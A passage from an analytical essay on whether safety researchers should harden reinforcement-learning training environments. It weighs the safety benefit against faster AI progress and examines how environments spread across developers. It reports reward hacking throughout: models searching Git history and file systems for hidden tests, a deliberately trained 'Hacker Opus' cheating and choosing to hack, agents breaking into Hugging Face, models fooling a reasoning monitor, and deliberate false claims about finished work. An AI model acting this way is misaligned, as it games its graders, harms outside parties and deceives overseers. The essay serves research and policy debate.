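Deadlines make this worse. CMLKevin and Sun, citing conversations with employees, say that Chinese developers put too few people on faulty environments because project leaders want senior researchers to work on capabilities and companies think they would lose too much by slowing development. They estimate that the main Chinese developers each have only five to ten people working on alignment and harm reduction. They are seeking donations and partners to audit environments themselves, so they have an interest in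 reporting a shortage. Their estimate also leaves out the engineers who build environments, who may do most of the hardening, as Xiaomi's work suggests. But a team whose main job is to supply enough tasks for the next training run will tend to fix only the faults that disrupt it.

The behavior of finished models also suggests that developers miss many flaws in their training environments. In Gui's hardened environment, the models that searched for answers often read the project history first, then Git's internal storage, and finally searched the whole file system for hidden tests or a newer copy of the code. If models learned this in leaky training environments, as Gui believes, some of the most experienced developers closed those leaks too late or not at all. Barber and Denain wrote in January that models had become better at avoiding reward hacking over the previous year. Jain's later audit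 suggests the opposite, at least for Anthropic's Opus models, because Opus 4.8 gained far more from leaked answers than Opus 4.6 had.

### What changed after the Hugging Face incident

At the end of August 2026, some weeks after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic announced in a post called *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks and halted external cyber evaluations. Xiaomi and General Reasoning hardened their environments to train better models, whereas Anthropic gave up some training for a while. A pause gives staff time to look for problems they would otherwise have left for later, though they still have to fix what they find.

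Anthropic also investigated what bad environments do to a model. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 study in which Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst environments they could find. The resulting model, Hacker Opus, cheated on many graded tasks and chose to hack when they recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face attack. But on tests unrelated to hacking, benchmarks or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary Opus. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot unless the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible.

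This effect is narrower than the one Anthropic reported in 2025, so it is better news for the safety of ordinary users. But a developer can't rely on user complaints to expose the problem, because someone who asks such a model for everyday help, with no mention of a score, may never see anything wrong. To find the problem, the developer has to test the model with a visible grader and a chance to misbehave, and it has little commercial reason to do so unless it already suspects something.

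An incident also puts pressure on a company only if people hear about it. In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Colville looked at what Chinese developers disclose in their technical papers. The papers describe agents that misused network access they already had and in some cases crashed internal systems. None reports that an agent broke out of a properly secured environment or harmed an outside party. This may be because it never happened, but many of these companies don't publish the details of their internal safety tests. Chinese rules require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public, and the United States has no comprehensive federal law that guarantees public disclosure. OpenAI and Anthropic published their incidents largely by choice.

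### Which repairs would happen without outside help

Developers will almost certainly close the loopholes that spoil a training run or produce absurd scores. General Reasoning audited its environments every one to three days, so an outsider who had reported the fake compiler would probably have saved the company only a few days. Developers will also almost certainly fix a well-known leak in their own coding tasks once their staff see the model using it. Working on these problems mainly takes up an outside researcher's time. It adds very little safety, but it also speeds up AI progress very little, because the capability gain was coming anyway.

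Other repairs tend to come late. People in the industry told Barber and Denain in January 2026 that models would cheat by checking out future commits, yet Xiaomi's September release still had solutions in the project's own branches. Developers usually find new exploits only after a model has started using them. Even a short delay can matter, because an audit every few days could miss the short period in which a model switches to cheating, which is when misalignment rose in Jose and Stastny's experiments. A better hack agent, run before training starts, could therefore prevent harm that even a quick repair would come too late to undo. It would still speed up capabilities somewhat, because it would save the developer computing time.

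Repairs are least likely to happen when no company gains much from them. One example is closing a loophole in tasks that the model could have solved honestly, which barely changes the finished product. Another is fixing a flaw in an environment that its makers have already released. A company that trains on the release will fix its own copy, as General Reasoning did, but it has no strong reason to check the tasks it doesn't use or to make sure that others get the repair. Outsiders can do this work from public files, as Rajan's audit shows. They can't do the same for loopholes in a developer's private environments, because they would need both the tasks and the model's attempts, which developers have so far mostly kept private.

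## How environment work reaches other developers

A safety researcher may harden an environment for one careful developer, but other developers can still get the environment or learn how to harden their own. They can buy, download or steal it, train on another model's attempts in it, or hire the people who built it. In some of these cases they get the tasks themselves, which teach a model new skills, while in others they learn only which flaws to look for.

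### Selling the same environment several times

An environment is software, so a second copy costs the vendor almost nothing. Two founders of environment companies independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive contracts cost roughly four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. A vendor that can sell copies to $n$ customers at a price $P$ should want at least $nP$ for an exclusive deal. The higher price therefore suggests that vendors expect an ordinary environment to reach roughly four or five buyers, though they may also charge extra because some customers will pay for secrecy.

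A task that costs \$1,000 on non-exclusive terms costs another \$3,000 to \$4,000 to keep from competitors. A developer might pay that for tasks that reveal its plans, but has less reason to pay it for routine bug fixes. Vendors also have a reason to sell quickly. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, points out that an environment loses value as models improve, because a strong model can eventually produce the example answers or even the environment itself.

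If someone reports a loophole to a vendor and the vendor repairs the product, every later customer gets the repair, whether careful or careless. A developer that repairs only its own copy keeps the benefit to itself.

Exclusive terms cover the product but not what the vendor learned while making it. In ChinaTalk's example, a vendor builds a copy of PowerPoint in which models practise making slides. The first version may have bugs, or a grader that rewards the wrong things. The vendor can then avoid the same mistakes when it builds something similar for the customer's competitor, so exclusivity gives the least protection to knowledge gained from hardening. Surge AI, one of the largest vendors, advertises "RL environments built by the same experts behind our frontier-lab work".

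Theft can also get around a contract. Kannegieter recounts in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that a group called Lapsus$ claimed in March 2026 to have stolen four terabytes of data, including source code, from the vendor Mercor. The data was reportedly offered for \$1 million, without exclusivity, which is less than the \$1.5 million or more that Mercor was paying its contractors each day. Meta paused its contracts with Mercor within days. Nobody outside has established how much training data the thieves got, so the case shows that vendors are vulnerable but not that any environment reached another developer.

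### American vendors and Chinese developers

In November 2026, ChinaTalk published an investigation into American vendors that work for Chinese AI developers. It drew on data its writers had accessed, an anonymous source at a Chinese developer, and earlier reports by Forbes and the research firm SemiAnalysis. It named nine companies: Mercor, Surge AI, Turing, AfterQuery, Abundant, Pareto, DeccanAI, Eaglepoint and Invisible. As EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) notes, the evidence differs from company to company, and the list doesn't establish that all nine sold environments. The clearest case is Mercor, since the data ChinaTalk saw indicated that it had sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba.

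The half-billion-dollar estimate is weaker than the evidence of individual sales. Forbes had reported that the six largest Chinese developers spent that amount each year on American data-labelling firms. According to EconoTimes, Forbes got the figure from two entrepreneurs, who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The figure covers data work in general, and nobody has published a separate one for environments.

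The few company figures available add up to far less than the estimate. ChinaTalk cites reports that AfterQuery gets half of its \$100 million in annual revenue from China, and that Mercor got 2% of its revenue there in the second quarter of 2026. If Mercor earns about \$1 billion a year, as reports suggested in the spring, its Chinese revenue would be about \$20 million. Together the two companies would account for about \$70 million, or a seventh of the estimate. Either other vendors sell much more to China or the estimate is too high.

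Buying environments gives Chinese developers tasks and also saves them time. ChinaTalk says they have bought the same products as OpenAI and Anthropic because they know those products work. Otherwise they would have to find the bad environments by training in them. According to one study that ChinaTalk cites, generating attempts takes more than 70% of the time in RL post-training. This step also needs a lot of fast memory, which Chinese chips lack. The consultant Sean Cai told Forbes that much of the data behind American models' progress also ends up at Chinese developers. Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*, a summary of the Forbes investigation, says this lets them skip months of development and testing.

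Mercor's specialists wrote 1,928 tasks for further training of Qwen3.5, a large open model from Alibaba. Mercor reports that the training raised the model's success rate on 480 separate tasks from 16.1% to 27.3%. At the usual prices, a training set of that size would cost about \$400,000 to \$4 million. But Mercor was testing its own product, and the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from sound graders rather than from the tasks' subject matter. The guide that describes the training doesn't mention a sale to Alibaba.

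SemiAnalysis believes that Surge AI sold environments to the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai, and that these played a major role in improving their models Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. This is an outside firm's judgement rather than a measurement. Some researchers at Chinese developers have a low opinion of bought data and build their own environments.

A rough calculation leaves room for bought environments to be helping Chinese developers substantially. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind American ones, although the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power. Redwood Research's rule of thumb is that four times the effective computing power is worth half a year, so a 16-fold advantage should be worth a year. That leaves five or six months to explain. Bought environments may account for part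 of the difference, but so may better algorithms and training on American models' outputs. A country's total computing power is also a poor guide to how much one developer uses for one model.

The size of the gap between American and Chinese developers matters to people who want leading developers to slow down. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, by Qian, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argues that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects. If he is right, hardening that helps Chinese developers more than American ones reduces how much American companies can slow down. Qian doubts that the size of the lead decides the matter, because no one she asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough.

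ChinaTalk argues that the sales should alarm American policymakers, but that the business is more complicated than companies arming a rival. Its main concern is subjects such as hacking and biology, where an environment could teach dangerous skills, though EconoTimes notes that the investigation did not establish any sales in those areas. Dagher (2026) argues in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* that the US government can stop the sales under existing law. Opponents reply that restrictions could slow AI development worldwide and strengthen the few largest American companies.

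A ban would also leave room for Chinese suppliers. Osawa's *Why China’s Answer to Surge AI Got a \$1 Billion Valuation* reports on one that investors valued at \$1 billion when it had only \$30 million in orders. Meanwhile, the American vendor Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 to win more customers there, including Chinese developers, according to Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

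Hardened environments also improve safety at Chinese developers. If those companies have as few people working on alignment as CMLKevin and Sun estimate, their models may be the most likely to learn to cheat in training. Most of these companies let anyone download their best models, so a habit of cheating would spread with the model, as would any gain in ability.

### Open release

A published environment is available to every developer immediately and for free. Prime Intellect runs a public collection called the Environments Hub, where people share environments much as programmers share code on GitHub. In Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, an interview with two Prime Intellect staff, Johannes Hagemann says the aim is to give start-ups and other companies the infrastructure that is now available only inside the big developers. Prime Intellect has also offered bounties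 for new environments, some based on well-known test sets.

Trailing developers probably gain the most from public environment collections. A leading developer has its own environment teams and can pay for exclusive work, so a public set of bug-fixing tasks adds little. A newcomer may have nothing better and is less likely to check what it downloads. Public collections have many flaws, including the leaked solutions in Xiaomi's release, so hardening one helps the developers that have the most to gain in both capability and safety.

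Researchers can also publish a training environment without meaning to. Will Brown of Prime Intellect describes a test set as an environment that people use for measuring rather than training. A safety researcher who fixes the graders in a public test set just to get accurate scores also creates better training tasks for anyone willing to train on the test. Developers who do that can no longer rely on the test to measure their own models, but the models can still learn from it.

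Published methods spread as easily as published environments, and they apply to tasks the researcher has never seen. Once Xiaomi described its hack agent, any competent team could build one. The automatic hardening by Zeng and colleagues used a commercial language model, and the repairs by Lu and colleagues needed very little computing. A trailing developer needs some engineering skill to copy these methods, but not much money. Unlike a fixed set of tasks, a method stays useful after a model has mastered the tasks its inventors tried it on.

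### Reuse of successful attempts

A developer can benefit from an environment without doing RL in it. The developer can have a strong model attempt the tasks, keep the attempts that pass the grader, and train another model to imitate them, which is called *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT). One good attempt per task is enough for SFT, whereas RL needs several attempts with different scores. One founder told Barber and Denain that trailing developers tend to prefer using environments this way because large-scale RL is hard to set up and "it's easy to throw stuff into your SFT mix".

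Hardening matters here because the grader determines which attempts go into the data. In the earlier example of 64 attempts at a bug, the data would include 12 copied fixes and 4 real solutions if the loophole were open. Closing it would leave only the 4 real solutions. Repairing the environment later doesn't clean data already collected. If a developer sold or published the 16 attempts before anyone deleted the history, other models could still learn from them to copy fixes.

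An environment can help developers who never get access to it. If a leading developer trains a model in a private environment and then sells access to the model, a competitor can train on the model's answers. ChinaTalk's writers see this as a way for Chinese developers to benefit indirectly from American environments. The competitor has to wait for the model's release and gets only what shows in the model's outputs. How much developers gain from such imitation compared with RL seems to vary. ChinaTalk reports that the French developer Mistral got most of the gains in its Mistral Large 4 from RL, while Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 seems to have gained more from supervised fine-tuning. ChinaTalk considers bought environments arguably more important than imitation, because RL comes last in training and the final improvements are the hardest to get.

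### People who start environment companies

Researchers also carry knowledge with them when they change jobs or start companies. Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett founded Mechanize in 2025 after working at Epoch AI, whose studies of AI progress many safety researchers use. The company says it aims to automate the whole economy. Its founders argue that full automation would make people enormously richer and will happen whatever any single company decides. Critics objected that donors worried about AI risk had helped fund Epoch AI, and that the founders were now using expertise built up there to speed up AI.

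Even if automation is inevitable, one company's work can affect when it arrives, and the critics want more time to prepare, so inevitability doesn't fully answer their objection. Mechanize promotes its product by arguing that better tasks save developers large amounts of computing, which implies that its work speeds up automation somewhat. How much depends on whether other vendors would have supplied equally good tasks.

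Few companies had followed this path by November 2025. Ryan Kidd of MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, said then that he knew of only two such start-ups that had come out of AI safety, Mechanize and Calaveras, compared with about 150 organisations that promote safety. A critic in the same discussion, who thought selling loosely safety-related environments to big developers probably does harm, replied that the business had only just become very profitable. He offered to bet that many more such start-ups would appear within one or two years. The auditing project that CMLKevin and Sun proposed in 2026 would repair existing environments instead of selling new ones.

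### What a safety researcher can hold back

A researcher can't stop competitors from imitating a finished model or hiring former colleagues. It is possible to limit the other ways the work spreads, but doing so sacrifices some safety.

A seller of environments can insist on an exclusive contract with a developer that takes precautions. If the seller could otherwise have made four or five ordinary sales, they lose 75% to 80% of the income unless the customer pays extra to make up the difference. The tasks then stay with one developer, at least for a while. But the other developers, likely including those with the weakest checks, keep training in the gameable environments they already have.

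Reporting a defect privately does less to speed up other developers' work. A developer that learns of a loophole in its own environment can close it without anyone else getting a new task, and most of the safety benefit remains, since the models training in that environment are the ones at risk. Private reports don't work for public collections, because people who have already downloaded a copy won't know to replace it when the maintainer repairs the original. They also leave other developers without evidence they need, such as Rajan's counts of weak tests, which help them identify collections to distrust. Publishing after a delay, as security researchers often do with software flaws, preserves much of the benefit of sharing that evidence and gives the developer who was told first a short head start.

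A researcher can also publish a detector, meaning a program that spots cheating in a model's attempts, without publishing any tasks. Developers could then use it on their own environments, which would spread the safety benefit widely without teaching models any new subject. Withholding the tasks would limit capability gains less than it seems to, because most of the improvement that Lu and colleagues measured came from no longer rewarding cheating. A developer with no monitoring would therefore get much of the speed-up from the detector alone. Publishing a detector that models learn to fool, as they learned to fool a monitor that read their reasoning, could also make cheating harder to find at every developer that adopted it.

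## Weighing the safety gain against the speed-up

Keeping an environment or a detector private limits the speed-up but also gives up some of the safety benefit. To choose sensibly, a researcher has to compare the two effects, and then weigh them against what else the same time could achieve.

### Differential progress

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that people probably can't prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but can influence how fast different technologies develop and perhaps the order in which they arrive. He therefore recommended *differential technological development*, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of others. In biotechnology, this would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying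 biological weapons for as long as possible.

Bostrom also considered developments that help attack and defence equally. He called them neutral for security, unless a responsible country makes them and gains an advantage over its potential enemies. Hardening looks like such a development, since it improves both a model's conduct and its abilities. A researcher who hardens environments only for a careful developer relies on something like Bostrom's exception.

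*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) says that putting the idea into practice requires foreseeing a technology's effects and changing when it arrives relative to others, and finds that both are sometimes possible. It recommends advancing defensive and safety technologies, as well as *substitutes*, which do a similar job at lower risk. Inoculation prompting might count as a substitute for hardening. The original version presented the idea as a principle of responsible innovation, while the 2023 revision calls it one way to find options that then need a fuller assessment.

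The more modest description suits hardening better, because the idea works best when the protective technology is separate from the dangerous one, as when a government funds vaccines without funding weapons. An engineer who hardens a training environment can't separate the safety gain from the speed-up.

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) ask safety researchers to measure capability spillovers, which they call "capabilities externalities", alongside the safety benefit. Their example is anomaly detection, which means noticing inputs that differ from what a model was trained on. More accurate image classifiers tend to be better at this too, so a method that only raises accuracy will improve the safety score, but no more than ordinary progress would have. To count as differential progress, the method has to do better on safety than the trend predicts for a model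 of that accuracy. As a further precaution, they advise safety researchers to avoid general capability gains altogether.

Hardening fails the precautionary test, because repairing the loopholes in the Tencent experiment doubled the rate of real solutions. It probably passes the test against the trend. Comparisons between Claude Opus models and between DeepSeek models showed that more capable models don't reliably cheat less, so a model that becomes more capable and also stops cheating does better than the trend.

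Beating the trend doesn't guarantee a safer world, though. Suppose a new model misbehaves a third as often as the old one and scores twice as high on capability tests, but does four times as much damage when it misbehaves. Measured safety has improved more than measured capability, yet the expected damage is a third higher. Comparing safety with capability also doesn't show whether someone else would have done the work, or whether the researcher had something better to do.

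### A simple account

A short formula can include all of these considerations. Let $S$ be the risk that the work's safety effect removes, and $K$ the risk that its speed-up adds. Let $a_s$ and $a_k$ be the additionality of each. Finally, let $O$ be the net good that the researcher would do in the best alternative job. The net value of the work is then

$$V = a_s S - a_k K - O$$

$S$, $K$ and $O$ need the same unit, such as thousandths of a percentage point of the probability of a catastrophe. The table uses purely illustrative values of $S = 10$, $K = 8$ and $O = 3$.

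| Situation | $a_s$ | $a_k$ | Value before subtracting $O$ | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else would do the work | 1 | 1 | +2.0 | −1.0 |
| Developers would soon do most of it | 0.2 | 0.2 | +0.4 | −2.6 |
| Mostly the safety gain is additional | 0.6 | 0.1 | +5.2 | +2.2 |
| Mostly the speed-up is additional | 0.2 | 0.6 | −2.8 | −5.8 |

Both supporters and critics of the work say that developers would harden their environments anyway, supporters to play down the speed-up and critics to play down the benefit. If the two additionalities are equal, the value before subtracting $O$ is $a(S-K)$. A low $a$ then reduces both the benefit and the speed-up, which brings the value closer to zero without changing its sign. In the second row, the work does slightly more good than harm, but it is a poor use of time for someone who could achieve 3 elsewhere. It is worthwhile only for someone whose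 best alternative is worth less than 0.4.

"Developers would do it anyway" therefore favours the work only if it applies more to the speed-up than to the safety gain. Before subtracting $O$, the work does more good than harm if

$$\frac{a_s}{a_k} > \frac{K}{S}$$

A single repair could improve safety more than it speeds up capabilities, and timing is one possible reason. If a developer closes a loophole halfway through a training run, the model can still learn to fix bugs in the second half, but it may already have become more broadly misaligned. In that case, an outsider who gets the loophole closed before training starts would improve safety a good deal and capabilities only a little.

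The capability gain can also be larger than the safety gain. A developer that already uses inoculation prompting may have most of the protection against wider misconduct, so closing the loophole adds little safety. It still brings almost all of the capability gain, because the loophole was open until then. A safety researcher who does the repair in that case could easily end up in the last row.

Nielsen (2024) frames the larger problem as aligning a society's values and institutions, including the market, with differential technology development. The market already pays for environment repairs that improve the product. The difficulty is getting people to make repairs that don't improve the product, for which $a_s$ is more likely to exceed $a_k$.

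### The precedent of human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a well-known case of safety research that made AI more useful. In June 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika cited training on user preferences as an example of safety work that also improves capabilities, because users prefer smarter models. That November, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months after its release.

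In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano defended his work on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He argued that researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until someone has put the basic solution into practice. More ambitious proposals, such as having models debate each other before a human judge, use the same technical ingredients. Building the basic version also shows which predicted failures really happen.

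Readers challenged Christiano in the comments, and much of the argument was about the size of $K$. One critic thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and OpenAI's earlier GPT-3, and gave it at least half the credit for ChatGPT's impact. Christiano gave more weight to the chat format, ease of access and the public's failure to notice earlier progress. He thought training a model to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

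The closest thing to a test was a comparison between two older OpenAI models: text-davinci-002, trained to imitate highly rated answers, and its successor, text-davinci-003, trained with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed real but modest differences. But some readers noted that the models may also have differed in their underlying data. Ordinary test questions also don't show how a chatbot behaves when users try to provoke it, which matters a great deal to a company deciding whether to release one.

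The critic estimated that ChatGPT had brought an extra \$10 billion of investment into AI, out of a total of \$200 to \$500 billion. Christiano was willing to accept this 2% to 5% increase, but thought it would bring advanced AI forward by only a week or two. He estimated that the ChatGPT release as a whole would bring it forward by one to four weeks. The critic estimated eight to sixteen weeks, partly because the new money would go more directly into building general AI. If at least half of that speed-up came from RLHF, then RLHF accounts for four to sixteen weeks on the critic's figures. Christiano's "wild" guess was that his own work on RLHF and early language models had sped up advanced AI by a few days.

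They also disagreed about whether others would have developed RLHF anyway. Christiano thought somebody was bound to once it became commercially important. The critic replied that no other company focused on capabilities had set up its own version, except Anthropic, where many of the same people now worked. When Christiano said that the team behind ChatGPT would have done it, the critic objected that the team's leader also cared about safety and might have listened to arguments against it.

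This exchange shows how the formula can mislead. A researcher who counts like-minded colleagues among the people who would do the work anyway will estimate a low additionality, and so will each of those colleagues. If they all go ahead for that reason, they may together cause a speed-up for which none of them feels responsible. A community deciding on a common policy should therefore ask what people outside it would have done.

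One comment argued that Christiano's work on RLHF was neutral if others would have developed it anyway, and harmful because of the speed-up if they wouldn't have. The first claim is roughly right when both additionalities are close to zero, although Christiano replied that doing things sooner matters. The second claim leaves out the safety term, $a_s S$, and Christiano pointed out that a harmful effect has to be compared quantitatively with the good ones.

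On Christiano's account, timing also made the two additionalities differ. His team developed RLHF before it had much commercial value, so safety researchers could start on the next problem early. Others would have built the method by the time products needed it. This case resembles the third row of the table. But if the critic is right that nobody else was close to building it, $a_k$ was also high.

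The argument against his work's impact that Christiano found most compelling concerns $O$. Most of the follow-up research didn't work well with GPT-3 and seems to have started working only later. He had expected interesting results from much smaller models, but was off by a factor of about a hundred. Safety researchers could have left RLHF to others and spent the intervening years on methods that suit small models.

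Companies already spend heavily on hardening, unlike early RLHF, so both additionalities are probably lower. But the RLHF precedent suggests that a repair companies neglect does not necessarily have a small $K$. According to the critic, who admitted that this might be a faulty memory, Christiano had once thought a large commercial effect unlikely because people focused on capabilities would otherwise have been working on RLHF already. Yet if the critic's figures for RLHF are anywhere near right, companies can overlook something worth several weeks of progress.

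### Whether safety research needs more capable models

Some people doubt that $S$ and $K$ can be weighed against each other, because they think safety research advances only as models do. Leading developers often argue that some dangers appear only in capable models and some protective methods work only with them, so a speed-up would itself bring some safety progress.

Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that researchers can work on plenty of neglected safety problems without advancing capabilities, while general capability is "obviously not neglected". Safety researchers can also let others build stronger models and then study those models.

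Some research on reward hacking has not needed the most capable models. Skalse and colleagues proved their theorem without a language model, and both the Tencent team and Jose and Stastny used models that anyone can download. But the most striking results on wider misconduct came from Claude, and small models could not have shown how hundreds of capable agents would cooperate in an attack on another company. Stronger models therefore help safety research, but this is mainly a reason to give safety researchers access to the models that developers are building anyway, and a much weaker reason for safety researchers to speed up the next one.

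A speed-up also leaves less time for safety research, and extra staff can't always make up for it. Some safety problems can't be split among many people because each step depends on the last. Suppose such a problem needs ten years of work and advanced AI is eleven years away. If AI arrives two years sooner, the solution comes a year too late, however many people work on it.

Christiano expects most of the effective safety work to happen when systems are much closer to posing a risk, because people can then study real cases of reward hacking and deception. He thinks losing a week to a speed-up matters little early on, and he noted that not much work to reduce AI risk was happening per week in 2018. By the same reasoning, a speed-up that did little harm during the early work on RLHF could do much more in 2026, when agents have broken into other companies' systems and researchers have such cases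 to study.

He also argued that holding back useful methods creates an *overhang*, in which people underestimate AI for longer and progress is more abrupt when they catch up. One reader replied that it would be better if everyone then decided not to rush. In the case of hardening, the overhang would be the ability that models fail to gain or show because their environments are leaky. If the rough estimates are right that closing every loophole at a leading developer is worth at most about a month of progress, closing them late would cause a jump of no more than about a month.

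### A speed-up that nobody can measure

Researchers can measure how much repairs change a model's test scores, but converting that into a change in the probability of a catastrophe requires a long series of guesses. Even the sign of $K$ is open to dispute. In 2002, Bostrom thought it desirable to get superintelligence early, despite its own dangers, because it would help reduce other risks, such as those from nanotechnology. Someone who still believes this would give $K$ a negative value. With $K = -8$, the second row of the table changes from −2.6 to +0.6, so even work that developers would mostly have done anyway becomes worthwhile.

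Researchers who think $K$ is positive can often decide whether to do the work without knowing exactly how dangerous a speed-up would be. In the third row, with $a_s = 0.6$ and $a_k = 0.1$, the net value stays positive until $K$ reaches 30, nearly four times the assumed figure. In the second row, the work isn't worth doing even if $K$ is zero, because the safety gain of 2 is less than the 3 available elsewhere.

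The result depends more heavily on $S$. In the third row, the net value falls to zero if $S$ is about 6.3 instead of 10. An error of that size is quite possible, since learning to cheat led to a lot of wider misconduct in Claude but almost none in Kimi. Studying how hardening affects a model's dispositions might therefore improve the estimate more than refining forecasts of the speed-up.

This doesn't work when $a_k$ is high. In the last row, if $K$ is above about 3.3, the work does more harm than good even before subtracting $O$, and people who agree on everything else could easily disagree about whether $K$ is that high. Hendrycks and Mazeika's advice to avoid capability gains makes most sense here, since it protects against underestimating $K$.

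### Whether small speed-ups matter

Christiano's general expectation is that safety research contributes only a small part of total capability progress. Few people do it, they aren't trying to speed things up, and extra hands add less and less in a crowded field. For hardening, suppose that closing all the loopholes at a leading developer would save a month. If a group closes a tenth of them, the gain is roughly three days, and if a fifth of that is additional, it comes to little more than half a day. (This assumes that the gain is proportional to the number of repairs, which it wasn't in the Tencent experiment.)

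The same factors that reduce the group's speed-up to half a day also reduce its contribution to safety, and closing a tenth of the loopholes removes only part of the risk. If fifty groups each caused half a day of speed-up, the total would be 25 days, and it would be inconsistent to add up their safety gains but not their speed-ups. A small $a_k K$ is reassuring only if it is small relative to an equally realistic estimate of $a_s S$.

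A small speed-up doesn't necessarily compound, though people also worry that it will, especially now that AI helps to build the next generation of AI. Suppose that some measure of capability doubles every four months and a one-time improvement raises it by 10%. That is worth $4 \times \log_2 1.1 \approx 0.55$ months, or about 17 days. A year later, capability is eight times as high and the 10% is larger in absolute terms, but progress is still 17 days ahead. Even if AI speeds up its own development, every later level of capability arrives earlier by the same amount of time, as long as the pace of progress depends only on the level already reached. The lead may shrink if progress also depends on things with their own timetable, such as the construction of chip factories.

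The head start grows if the work also changes the pace of progress, for example by attracting new money or competitors. Apart from shorter timelines, the critic worried most that ChatGPT would draw more organisations into the race, some of them less careful than those already in it. A routine repair inside one company is unlikely to do that, but a free, well-made collection of environments that lets newcomers train competitive models could. Its $K$ would then be much larger than the number of days saved at first.

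### Earlier deployment

Hardening can also increase risk by making a model good enough to sell sooner. A company won't release a coding agent that cheats on its customers' work, but it may release one that no longer visibly cheats. If the company considers only the risk to its own business, it will accept more risk than is good for everyone else. A safety improvement that brings the model's risk just below the company's limit could then lead to a release that is still too dangerous for the public.

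Hendrycks and Mazeika mention a similar objection, that safety work creates a false sense of security. In 2022 they thought this was mostly a future danger, because many companies still lacked credible safety efforts, but they advised the field to be on guard. Hardening environments calls for this caution more than most safety work, because it can remove the cheating people notice while leaving reward-seeking in place. The developer might then take the absence of cheating as proof that the model is honest.

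Christiano doubts that leaving such problems unsolved does any good. He thinks companies would cover them up with another quick fix, and that it is far too optimistic to expect superficial failures to push people into deeper solutions. He says that keeping AI unhelpful to slow it down is like opposing improvements in the tax code so that people will resent taxes more.

Events since then suggest that visible failures sometimes change what companies do. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. But that attack harmed an outside company, and the next failure may be too severe to serve as a useful warning. Leaving known loopholes open in the hope of such warnings would be dangerous. A researcher can instead add the risk of earlier deployment to $K$. In the third row of the table, $a_k K$ would have to rise from 0.8 to more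 than 3 before the work stopped being worthwhile.

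## Which kinds of environment work favour safety

Environment work ranges from writing spreadsheet exercises to building tasks that models are meant to cheat on. People who argue about whether safety researchers should do it often have different kinds in mind, with different effects on safety and on the pace of AI progress.

### A dispute about selling environments

In November 2025, Ryan Kidd of MATS argued in *AI safety undervalues founders* that the field should encourage more people to start organisations. Oliver Habryka, who heads the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, replied that young people who take this advice will by default end up making "vaguely safety-adjacent RL environments that get sold to big labs". He guessed, without confidence, that such environments make things worse, and was fairly confident that they don't make things much better. Part of his reasoning was that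 market forces don't favour safety. An ordinary start-up can tell from its sales whether it is doing something useful, but AI developers will also pay for environments that do nothing to reduce risk.

Another commenter thought the work was net positive, though people who know the field well could do more good with most technical safety research. Their main argument was that better training would make serious misconduct easier to tell from accidents. Today's models often write insecure code, or claim to have finished a task when they haven't, almost always without any plan behind it. A model that did so deliberately, to create an opening it could use later, would look the same. Suppose a model makes false claims about its work in 500 of 10,000 tasks, and one of them is part of a deliberate plan. A developer might have to investigate all 500 to find it. If better training cut the accidents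 to nine, only ten cases would remain, few enough for the developer to use an alarm that goes off at every one.

The commenter was less sure about two other benefits. Training in such environments might also reduce real misalignment, at least until models far exceed human ability. Models that flatter less might help alignment research more than capability research, because alignment research more often lacks a clear test of success.

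The main drawback, in the commenter's view, is that AI companies would look more competent and less reckless than they are, and the public would see fewer warning signs. But companies will build the environments that most improve their image anyway. If a company skips this training and something goes wrong, it can convincingly promise to do the training next time. A failure despite the training is harder to excuse. The commenter's case also assumes a better than even chance that ordinary methods, done well, can produce AI systems trustworthy enough to align more powerful ones. Someone who thinks those methods will fail has less reason to improve them.

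Habryka answered that the results would vary a lot, and that most such environments would just make models "more helpful" and serve as general training data. He gave the example of an environment for navigating Wikipedia, which its makers might promote as a safety product because it reduces hallucinations. He thought this would simply advance capabilities. He was more interested in environments that train models to monitor other models, and wanted to assess how good or bad particular ones would be.

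They disagree mostly about what people would actually build, and neither offered data on that. The argument about accidents is also incomplete, because a model that had learned to make false claims only where nobody could check them would also bring the count down from 500 to ten, and the deliberate false claim might not be among the ten. Fewer visible false claims help only if training makes the model more honest, and not just more careful about where it makes them.

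### Reward hacking as a research problem

*Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* (2025) argues that more safety researchers should work on reward hacking in general. Reward hacking already happens in widely used products, so researchers can test their ideas on real examples. It could also undermine safety research, because a model rewarded for apparent success might produce alignment methods that look promising but don't work. Companies might settle for a quick fix that trains away only the cheating that people notice. Outsiders with strong evidence for a better method could persuade them to adopt it.

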